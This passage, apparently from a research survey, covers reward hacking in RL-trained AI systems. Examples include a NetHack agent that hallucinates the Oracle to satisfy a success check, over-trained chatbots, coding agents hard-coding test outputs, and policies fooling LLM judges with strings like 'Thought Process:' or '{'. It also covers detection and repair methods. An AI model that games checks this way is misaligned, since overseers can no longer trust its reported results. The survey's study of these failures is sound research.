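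In other tasks, the agent gets a reward only when it reaches a certain dungeon level. For the third and fourth levels, agents trained on the game's reward alone never succeeded, and adding a standard novelty bonus did not help. Motif made substantial progress on both.

### The Oracle task

The hardest task gives 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down in one branch of the dungeon. The agent is supposed to fight its way down, find the stairs on each level, take the right branch and arrive alive. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. Motif succeeded about 30% of the time when trained on both rewards.

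Yet the agent almost never went past the first level. It had learned a different routine:

1. It stays alive for thousands of steps until it meets a yellow mold, one of the game's hundreds of kinds of monster. *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, a post by Pierluca D'Oro, who co-led the project, describes the agent running in circles while it waits.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate. The game now displays every monster as some other creature, chosen at random.
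3. It lets another monster come close and does not attack, even if the monster attacks first.
4. If it survives long enough, the monster eventually looks like the Oracle.

The success check tested whether a character that looked like the Oracle was next to the agent. It did not account for hallucination, so it recorded a success.

The agent may have stopped fighting because a living monster could still come to look like the Oracle. As a rough estimate, suppose the game picks a new appearance for the monster every turn from 400 equally likely creatures. Over 200 turns, the chance that it looks like the Oracle at least once is 1 − (399/400)²⁰⁰, or about 39%. Killing the monster early would remove most of that chance.

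Dharna and colleagues' 2026 collection gives the success rate as 40%, compared with 30% in the original paper. The 30% figure is better documented because the original paper's main experiments average ten training runs, while the account gathered for the collection does not say how many runs it covers or explain the difference. Both figures are for the original task, which counts a hallucinated Oracle as a success, so neither shows how often an agent reached the real one.

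Klissarov and colleagues also built a version of the task, called oracle-sober, that counts a success only if the agent is not hallucinating. Motif still solved it some of the time, though less often than the original, so the method could do the intended task. The paper reports only success rates for this version, not how the agents played, so they may have found some other shortcut.

### Which reward the agent hacked

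The flaw was in the game's human-written reward. An agent that hallucinates the Oracle in 30% of episodes earns an average of 15 points without ever doing the task, while an agent that really reaches the Oracle in 10% of episodes averages only 5. The success check and the intended goal were therefore a hackable pair, by Skalse and colleagues' definition, before Llama had compared any messages.

The message reward made the agent capable enough to find the flaw. An agent trained only on the game's reward got no useful signal because it never found either the Oracle or the trick. With the message reward, the agent learned to fight and survive, and an agent that lives for thousands of steps will sometimes meet a yellow mold. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' similar speculation that the language model's reward made the search powerful enough to reach rarer parts of the game.

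Results with different language models are consistent with this. Agents trained on the preferences of Llama 2 70B succeeded at the Oracle task much more reliably than those trained on the preferences of the 13B and 7B models. Since the success check also counts hallucinations, the 70B model's better preferences may simply have led to more hacking.

The agent may not have needed a language model to become this capable. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) tested a much cruder reward, which measured how similar the words of each message were to a written description of the goal. When this reward was divided by repeat counts, as Motif's was, it matched or came close to Motif on these tasks. In the original experiments, an agent that received the same reward for every message made no meaningful progress on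 the Oracle task. The reward does seem to need some way to distinguish the messages that matter, but rough word matching may be enough.

### Does "misalignment by composition" fit?

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, where optimising two rewards together can lead to misaligned behaviour even though optimising either one alone leads to aligned behaviour.

This can certainly happen. Suppose an agent can choose among three policies, of which A and B are acceptable and C is not.

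| Policy | First reward | Second reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Training on the first reward produces A, and training on the second produces B. Training on the sum of the two produces C, which neither reward alone would have favoured.

The NetHack case fits this pattern poorly. The agent trained on the Oracle reward alone behaved acceptably only because it had not learned any way to do the task. Its reward was already as high for a hallucinated Oracle as for the real one. With better exploration, it might have learned the same trick without a second reward.

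One experiment does support the researchers' term. They reworded Llama's prompt but kept nearly the same meaning. For example, the new prompt said "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked the model to comment on uncertainty. With the resulting reward, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. The faulty success check had not changed, and this agent was plainly capable enough to survive. The message reward therefore influenced which of the two solutions training found, as well as making the agent competent. On the ordinary score task, the same rewording made no significant difference.

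The term is therefore more useful as advice about testing than as an explanation of the flaw. Someone who tested each reward separately would have seen one agent play sensibly and another fail harmlessly, and might have concluded that the rewards were safe to combine.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the related danger that each added shaping reward gives the policy something new to exploit. This fits the step bonuses in DoorKey better than it fits the Oracle task, where the agent exploited the original reward and the added reward helped it do so.

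D'Oro also calls the behaviour wireheading, a term for interfering with the signal that indicates success instead of achieving it. The term fits well because eating the mold changes the observations that the agent and the success check receive, while the real Oracle remains several levels below.

### Finding the hack by watching the agent play

The agent's 30% success rate looked like a breakthrough, because earlier methods had made no progress on the task. Klissarov and colleagues discovered the hack only when they inspected what the agent was doing. The automatic check from the key-and-door experiments, which flags high reward with low success, would have missed it because the hack also raised the recorded success rate.

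Dharna and colleagues describe a similar discovery in StarCraft II, a strategy game. Rewards were rising, and the researchers thought their agents were learning to win small battles. When they looked at the behaviour, they saw the agents leaving the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary rules to stop this.

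The same collection includes a Minecraft agent that also triggered a false success. The agent could make an item appear without crafting it by clicking on the item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The reward function counted the item as obtained, but the agent could not use it. This hampered later tasks, since an agent cannot make a pickaxe with an unusable crafting table. The NetHack agent's hack had no such consequence, because the episode ended as soon as the check recorded a success.

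Inspection works best when a hack is common and easy to recognise. On the Oracle task, watching a few successful episodes would probably have been enough to find the hack. If a hack occurred in only 1% of episodes, a reviewer would need to watch about 300 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing it once. The reviewer also has to know what a correct solution looks like, which is easier for a NetHack task than for a long mathematical proof.

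A second measurement can make the search easier. The Oracle never lives on the first level, so a log of the deepest level reached in each successful episode would have exposed the contradiction automatically. Klissarov and colleagues already used dungeon depth to compare agents on the score task. But choosing the right measurement in advance requires some idea of how the agent might cheat, and few people would have predicted that it would use hallucinogens.

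Newer systems still exploit static checks. In their survey of reward hacking in large models, Wang and colleagues describe coding agents that write a test's expected outputs into their programs instead of solving the problem. They attribute such behaviour to sparse supervision and fragile evaluation environments, and the Oracle task had both.

### Asking the language model during play

Motif's reward model never changes once the agent starts training. Zheng and colleagues built ONI, which queries a language model while the agent plays. A separate server runs a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which labels new messages as helpful or unhelpful. A reward model trains on these labels while the policy trains. The server labels only about 810,000 messages in two billion steps, because labelling every observation would take far too long. The best version matched Motif on every task except the Oracle,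 where it still did well, and it needed no messages collected in advance.

ONI provides little evidence about exploitation. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that agents can hack the Oracle task and say they include it "for completeness". They do not report how their successful agents found the Oracle, so the success rates could include agents that travelled to it, agents that hallucinated it, or both. Querying the language model more often would not fix the success check, because the check is part of the game.

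Querying the language model during training may help more with loops that an agent repeats to collect the language model's own reward. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid dividing the reward by repeat counts, since counting is difficult in many practical settings. They showed the language model pairs of short sequences instead of single messages and told it to avoid repetitive ones. When they gathered new preferences during training, the agent explored about as well as it had with the counts.

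Both changes were necessary. When preferences were collected only before training, performance collapsed, probably because the reward model became outdated. A reward model that saw one observation at a time did about as badly. It couldn't distinguish the first opening of a door from the fiftieth, so it couldn't score the repetition lower.

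## A reward model trained on AI preferences: Constitutional AI and its over-trained chatbots

Unlike Motif's agent, a chatbot can repeat any phrase that its reward model scores too highly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that this happened at Anthropic, with a reward model that had learned to score harm from a language model's preferences.

### From a written principle to a reward

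The researchers wanted to train a harmless chatbot without any human labels for harm. People wrote 16 principles, the "constitution", and a language model applied them. In the first stage, which was supervised, a chatbot criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, and the researchers trained a new model on the revisions. The second stage, reinforcement learning, had five steps.

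1. The chatbot writes two answers to a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour.
2. A separate language model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random. One of the principles asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.
3. The researchers read off the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to (A) and (B), and rescale them to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 become a label of 0.75 for (A) and 0.25 for (B).
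4. A reward model trains on 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed with 135,296 in which people had chosen the more helpful answer.
5. The chatbot trains by reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot more harmless than one trained entirely on human labels, but the comparison somewhat favoured the AI labels. The researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explain a refusal over evasive ones. The human labels were collected earlier, when workers simply picked the more harmless answer, so they often rewarded evasion, which the designers did not want. The chatbot trained on those labels was rated less harmless late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this was because it was becoming more and more evasive.

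### Harsh replies and stock reassurance

With too much training, the chatbots responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or added the same comforting language, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one chatbot rejected the idea and explained why it was harmful. It then told the questioner that they were valued and worthy exactly as they were, and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more.

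The paper does not report how common these replies were or when in training they began. A stock phrase is easy to notice across a batch of answers, but each answer may look fine on its own.

It also doesn't trace the phrases to particular labels. A plausible explanation is that a kind sentence makes almost any answer look friendlier, so the chatbot can earn extra reward without working out what each user needs.

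### Softer labels

Bai and colleagues tried several remedies and judged them by the quality and diversity of the answers. They rewrote some principles to steer the feedback model away from over-reactive or accusatory answers, which seemed to help. Using all 16 principles, instead of the same one for every label, made the reward model's scores more robust.

They also changed how confident the labels were. Using the feedback model's probabilities as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. The reward model's training objective shows why this matters. If the label gives (A) a probability p, the loss is lowest when the score of (A) exceeds the score of (B) by

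ln(p / (1 − p)).

Training moves the two scores toward a gap of 0.41 for a label of 0.6, 1.39 for a label of 0.8 and 4.6 for a label of 0.99. No gap is large enough for a label of exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

The problem returned when the researchers asked the feedback model to reason step by step before choosing. Its reasoning usually ended by naming one answer, so the probabilities were close to 0% or 100% and no longer reflected uncertainty. Chatbots trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly, and limiting them to 40–60% helped more.

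The tighter limit discards nearly all information about how much better one answer is. The labels mostly record which answer won and set a small target gap between the two scores. If the chatbot's training includes a KL penalty, smaller gaps in reward also give the penalty more influence. But the limit applies only to pairs in the training data, so it doesn't cap the score of an answer unlike any in those pairs.

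### Errors in the labels and errors in the fit

Suppose each answer in the comparisons contains at most one reassuring sentence, and the labels favour answers with the sentence over those without it 60% of the time. The reward model learns to add about 0.4 points for the sentence. If it adds as much for every further one, an answer with ten gains 4 points, which corresponds to a 98% chance of being preferred to an answer with none. The comparisons provide no evidence against this, because no answer in them has more than one such sentence. The labels may be reasonable, but the reward model's fit extrapolates badly from them.

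Alternatively, the feedback model might choose the answer with ten reassuring sentences. The error is then in the labels, and a reward model that fits them perfectly will reproduce it. Collecting more labels from the same feedback model would not help, because a consistent bias toward reassurance does not average out over many comparisons as random mistakes tend to. The reward model would only learn the bias more precisely.

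A fixed reward model's errors tend to get worse as the chatbot's answers drift from the reward model's training data. At the start of reinforcement learning, the chatbot was the same model that had written the answers in the comparisons, so its answers resembled that data. Bai and colleagues expected this to hold "at least during early phases of RL". They also warn that reward model scores become less reliable at high values, and training pushes answers toward high scores. About 73% of the harmful prompts used in reinforcement learning also had no comparison in the reward model's data.

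New comparisons between the chatbot's current answers can correct the reward model's fit, as they did for the NetHack agents whose reward model had become outdated. Having a language model judge answers directly during training avoids the need to fit a separate reward model. Neither approach removes a bias in the language model that judges the answers.

To tell the two kinds of error apart, the researchers could show the feedback model an over-trained answer next to a plain one. If it chose the plain answer while the reward model scored the other higher, the error would be in how the reward model fit the labels. Bai and colleagues report no such test, but rewriting the principles seems to have reduced the harshness, which suggests that some of it came from the labels.

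### The same problem in DeepSeek-R1

During development, a much larger model also hacked a reward model trained on AI preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. The developers averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also made sure that the chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths across the dataset.

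These precautions address two well-known biases in labels, related to an answer's position and length. The reward model also had the same 671-billion-parameter architecture as DeepSeek-R1. The developers still saw reward hacking. Their plot shows the helpfulness reward rising during training while performance on CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, falls.

The KL penalty probably did little to restrain the policy. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, its coefficient was 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and the developers replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps. The second stage kept most of these settings. To limit reward hacking, the developers used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps.

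Contest problems give a useful warning because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on the reward model's score. The falling contest score shows that training was damaging the model's reasoning, but not whether its answers to ordinary questions were also getting worse, or which features of those answers the reward model overrated.

### REFORM: using the reward model to find its own mistakes

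Stopping early leaves the reward model's errors in place. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) try to find and correct them with a method called REFORM. People supplied the original preference labels in their two datasets, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data (42,537 training pairs) and PKU BeaverTails (about 75,000).

REFORM looks for good answers that score too low and bad answers that score too high. For the first kind, a language model trained to give good answers proposes its five most probable next tokens, and the search picks one that keeps the reward low and the text fluent. Repeating this token by token produces an answer that should be good but scores poorly. For the second kind, a model trained on reversed preferences proposes the tokens, and the search picks those that raise the reward.

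A new answer counts as a failure if it reverses the order of the original pair. In one example, a user asked how to launch a cyberattack on a financial institution. Both answers in the dataset gave advice, and the reward model scored them 3.28 and 2.08. The search found a refusal, with erratic capitals and spelling, that scored −1.21. The human label could only rank two harmful answers, so it did not train the reward model to favour refusing.

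The researchers search for variants of only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model separates most confidently. They label the new pairs automatically, add them to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. When they instead trained the old model further on the new pairs, its accuracy on BeaverTails fell to 51.5%, close to guessing. The enlarged datasets are reported as 10% larger than the originals, which equals two variants for every selected pair. Some variants failed to reverse the order and should have been filtered out, so the reported sizes may have been counted before filtering.

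On unaltered test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Both changes are within the noise for test sets of 512 pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang measured robustness by padding answers or by repeating, misspelling or capitalizing harmful words in them. They report an average improvement of 35–45%, although results for capitalization were slightly worse.

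This is weaker evidence about reward hacking than it appears. The robustness measure checks whether the better answer in each pair still outscores the worse one after the better answer is altered. But training a chatbot to raise its score encourages bad answers that the reward model overrates, not answers that it underrates. REFORM's search missed some of these overrated answers. It found more when it considered ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became less readable.

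Chatbots trained against the repaired reward model gave slightly less harmful answers, as rated by Google's Gemini. But the reinforcement-learning run used early stopping, so it doesn't show whether the repair would still work under the kind of over-training seen at Anthropic.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing: a second model that discounts suspicious scores

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network, the Auditor, to recognise when a policy is exploiting it. They say where their preference labels came from only for the sycophancy experiments, in which people supplied them.

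In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker learns to earn a high reward without the Auditor detecting it. The Auditor receives the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which the reward model computes its score. The Auditor learns from human-preferred answers, as examples of genuine quality, and from suspicious answers by the Hacker.

To select suspicious answers, the researchers compute S = (1 − C)G. G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer, in the activations, matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker answers score 1, 2 and 4, then G is 2. S is then 0.2 if C is 0.9, but 1.6 if C is 0.2, which makes the answer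 look like an exploit.

In the second stage, a new policy trains on the original reward multiplied by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimate of how likely the answer is to be genuine and γ sets the severity of the penalty. In one test, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. At γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. The rule works only with positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a number between 0 and 1 would raise it.

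The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing coding tests by hard-coding the expected outputs or altering the tests. The fourth column of results comes from retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers, a remedy similar to REFORM.

| Measure | Before RL | Standard PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
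|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
| Coding tasks gamed (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 43.7 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Held-out coding tests passed (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

The Auditor reduced exploitation more than retraining did, and it kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness. But the policy still gamed almost five times as many coding tasks as it had before reinforcement learning.

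The Auditor's accuracy is harder to determine. Beigi and colleagues report that it misclassified only 4–9% of genuine answers and exploits when used for training, but they also report an average AUC of 0.82, where AUC is the probability that the Auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit. Those error rates would imply an AUC of at least 0.88, so the two results must come from different test sets, and the Auditor's accuracy evidently depends on which answers it is tested on.

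Detection also depends on the type of exploit. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected padded answers fairly well, and one trained on padded answers did similarly on sycophancy, with AUCs of 0.75–0.77. Detection transferred less well between either of these and code gaming, with AUCs of 0.55–0.62, not far above chance (0.5). The hacking itself spread more easily. Training a Hacker only to game code raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%.

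Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss failures that come from the preference data. If a feedback model consistently favoured reassuring phrases, an answer full of them would differ from the rejected answer in the preferred direction. C would be high and S low, so the Auditor would probably never receive that answer as an example of an exploit.

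## Mathematics answers checked by a judge: empty strings that pass, and predicting which one training will find

A chatbot's reward model has to score answers without an answer key. Most mathematics problems used in training come with a reference answer, so a judge only has to decide whether the policy's final answer matches it. Policies have still earned full reward from such judges by answering with only a single bracket, or with two words and a colon.

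### Why rules are not enough

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the reference, as text or as a mathematical expression. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. About 99% or more of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct. But averaged over four datasets, the simplest checker recognised 86% of the correct answers and the best one 93%. For example, rules rejected 45° when the reference was π/4. On general-science questions, all three checkers missed more than 40% of the correct answers.

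A judge can recognise that two such answers are equal without having to solve the problem. It receives the reference and the policy's response, usually with the question, and returns yes or no. A response without any answer should be the easiest case, because there is nothing to compare with the reference.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and found that rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. They cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. There are exceptions, such as a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers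 but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### Random errors and errors that a policy can trigger

Training could tolerate these rates if a judge's errors were random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that random errors mainly slow training as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. In Cai and colleagues' figures, the language model's acceptance rate is 50 percentage points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and the rule-based checker's is 90 points higher.

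Errors that follow a pattern can do more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal sums, adding one fault at a time to an exact checker. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical format, the models stopped using the format and eventually did about as well as they would have without the fault. When it accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early. When it accepted every answer containing "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

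The two words had such different effects because they came with different behavior. A model that opened with "Certainly" still worked through the problem, while one rewarded for "python" learned to write code and then make up the code's output.

False rejections, by contrast, become rarer during training, because the policy learns to avoid whatever triggers them.

### Empty answers that judges accept

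Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that they discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 30,000 questions with reference answers, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which is about ten times as large. The trained model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model surged despite a KL penalty with coefficient 0.01.

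Afterwards, the researchers gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the policy's answers correct.

They then tested ten such strings on a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were phrases that usually introduce a solution, including "Solution" and its Chinese, Japanese and Spanish equivalents. The researchers submitted each string as the whole response to every question in five test sets, three of them mathematical, so every acceptance was a false positive. The general-purpose judges were instructed in their prompt to answer "NO" if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

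The table gives each judge's false-positive rate, averaged over all strings and test sets, and its highest rate for any one string on any one set. The last column gives the judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect).

| Judge | Average (%) | Highest (%) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 0.81 |
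| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 92.0 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | not reported |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 | 0.70 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | not reported |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models fine-tuned to check answers. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted two-thirds of the empty answers. The agreement test used a language model's real attempts at the problems, so it would not have revealed this weakness.

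Larger judges were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5B model had the lowest false-positive rate, but its verdicts barely agreed with GPT-4o's. The rate rose at 1.5B and 3B, fell at 7B and 14B, and rose again at 32B and 72B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges tend to solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on grade-school problems fell from 87.6% to zero.

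The results by difficulty give this explanation mixed support. If judges accept empty answers because they have solved the problem themselves, they should accept them more often on easy problems. GPT-4o did, accepting an average of 21.5% on grade-school problems and 3.6% on olympiad-level ones. Claude 4 Sonnet did the opposite, accepting 4.7% and 28.2%, even though it was the judge the researchers had sometimes seen solving problems itself.

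Asking the judge to reason first did not reliably help. With step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's overall rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Blocking known strings would not be enough either. A search of about 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to the known strings found "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted on half of the grade-school problems.

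### Retraining the judge on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues propose a simple repair. They took 20,000 questions from a set of 160,000 labelled examples and had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step. They kept only the first sentence of each answer, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average", and labelled each one as an incorrect answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples. The new examples included none of the ten test strings.

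The retrained judge's false-positive rate averaged 0.1% and was 2.9% at its highest, and its agreement with people was 0.90. Most of the improvement over the original model came from fine-tuning on the original 160,000 examples. Multi-sub RM, the same model fine-tuned on only those examples, had already lowered the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the truncated answers mainly reduced the rates that were still high.

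The researchers did not train a policy against the repaired judge, so they did not test whether a policy would find other strings. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026), as Gupta and Joshi summarise it, tested a similar repair during training, fine-tuning the judge on strings that had fooled it. Without the repair, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. The repair prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets, but a new search found strings that the repaired judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

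### The more accurate judge that a policy exploited

Huang and colleagues checked every answer with rules first, then used a judge to check only the answers the rules rejected. An answer earned the reward if either the rules or the judge accepted it. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO, and the judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Adding the judge raised the policy's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

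They then fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 of its own verdicts, keeping only those that agreed with GPT-4o. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the judge now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

This more accurate judge did worse in training. At around step 450, the policy's reward suddenly rose. GPT-4o, the reference judge, scored answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, and the scores it gave fell steeply towards the end. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The run's best benchmark average was 55.6, hardly better than with rules alone. On general-science questions, the best model trained with this judge scored 35.9% on a graduate-level test, slightly below the 36.4% it had scored before training.

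Applying the rules first did not protect against this. The rules correctly reject "{", but this rejection sends it to the judge, whose approval is enough to earn the reward.

Greater accuracy does not always bring more hacking. General-Verifier was even more accurate on the answers that the rules had rejected. It raised the benchmark average from 58.7 with rules alone to 60.6 when used in the same way on another mathematics dataset, with no sign of hacking. A third fine-tuned judge, xVerify, gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the reference judge's throughout training.

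Accuracy on ordinary answers evidently could not distinguish these judges, so the researchers used static probes, which feed a judge known tricks without training a policy. They tried 13 kinds of trick on 471 problems. The fine-tuned judge accepted empty symbols 29.5% of the time, against 5.9% for General-Verifier and 0.2% for xVerify. The original DeepSeek judge accepted them 23.6% of the time, yet no policy exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect the policy was too weak to find the flaw.

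GPT-4o was useful here as the reference judge. It agreed closely with people on ordinary answers (kappa of 0.93), but it accepted many of the empty openers in Zhao and colleagues' tests. If the policy had converged on "Solution" instead of "{", the two judges' scores might have diverged less.

### Exposure: how often a trick earns a reward

A static probe measures what a judge will accept, but not how often the policy will write it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two in a quantity they call exposure:

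exposure = N × p × FPR,

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Exposure is the number of rewards per step that the pattern can expect at the start of training.

In one run, the policy produced 256 answers per step, and two patterns competed. One was a claim that analysis with "my advanced algorithms" had shown the answer to be correct. The other was a claim that the answer was correct and could be proven by "the following theorems", without listing any theorems.

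- The "algorithms" claim made up 2.13% of the policy's answers, or about 5.5 per step. The judge accepted it on 61% of problems, so its exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3.
- The "theorems" claim made up 0.59% of answers, or about 1.5 per step. The judge accepted it on 90% of problems, so its exposure was 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4.

A static probe would have ranked the second claim as more dangerous, but the policy exploited only the first, starting at step 60.

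### Planting the patterns

The policy in all these experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B, hardly ever produced such answers on its own. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 families of tricks, 13 from Huang and colleagues' probe and one from Zhao and colleagues' work, and only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled responses fell into any of them. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the total exposure would have been below 0.03.

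The researchers therefore taught the policy the tricks before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by trick answers. Each of the 14 trick patterns replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They prepared three starting policies and rotated the percentages so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage. This changed how often the policy produced a pattern without changing the judge, so the experiment could show whether frequency itself mattered.

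They then estimated both parts of the exposure. They sampled each starting policy 4,000 times on each of two problem sets, one hard and one easy, and counted the patterns. They also submitted each pattern's string to the judge on 471 problems. This judge test must use the prompt and the exact string that will occur in training. In this audit, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the same model accepted it on 24% of the problems in the MATH dataset, and on 12% when the prompt left out the question.

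There were 36 main runs of 300 steps each, and in all of them the judge was the only source of reward.

| Runs | Judges | Problems | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Four core judges | Hard | 7 |
| 12 | Four core judges | Easy | 0 |
| 9 | Three judges held back for testing | Hard | 5 |
| 3 | One core judge, with no planted patterns | Hard | 0 |

Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice. For each pattern, the researchers measured the share of these answers that used it, were wrong and fooled the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited if this share was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations.

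### What exposure predicted

In all 12 runs with exploitation, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy initially produced it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs and the highest initial frequency in only 2. In 5 runs it was highest on neither measure.

Exposure also indicated whether the policy would exploit any pattern. In the main runs, the policy exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92. On hard problems, it exploited a pattern in 12 of the 13 runs whose highest exposure was at least 1.92, and in none of the 8 runs below that level.

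The time to onset also depended on exposure. A line fitted to the 12 first onsets gives

ln(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 ln(exposure),

so the onset step is roughly 280 divided by the exposure. Doubling the exposure from 2 to 4 brings the expected onset forward from about step 138 to about step 67. This is what would happen if a pattern needed a roughly fixed number of rewards to take off. In fact, the exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards each by their onset.

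The results help explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited the fine-tuned judge but not the original. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems. It exploited the original in one run, the only one in which an exposure reached 1.92. Huang and colleagues' own policy was larger and had no planted patterns, so its exposures are unknown.

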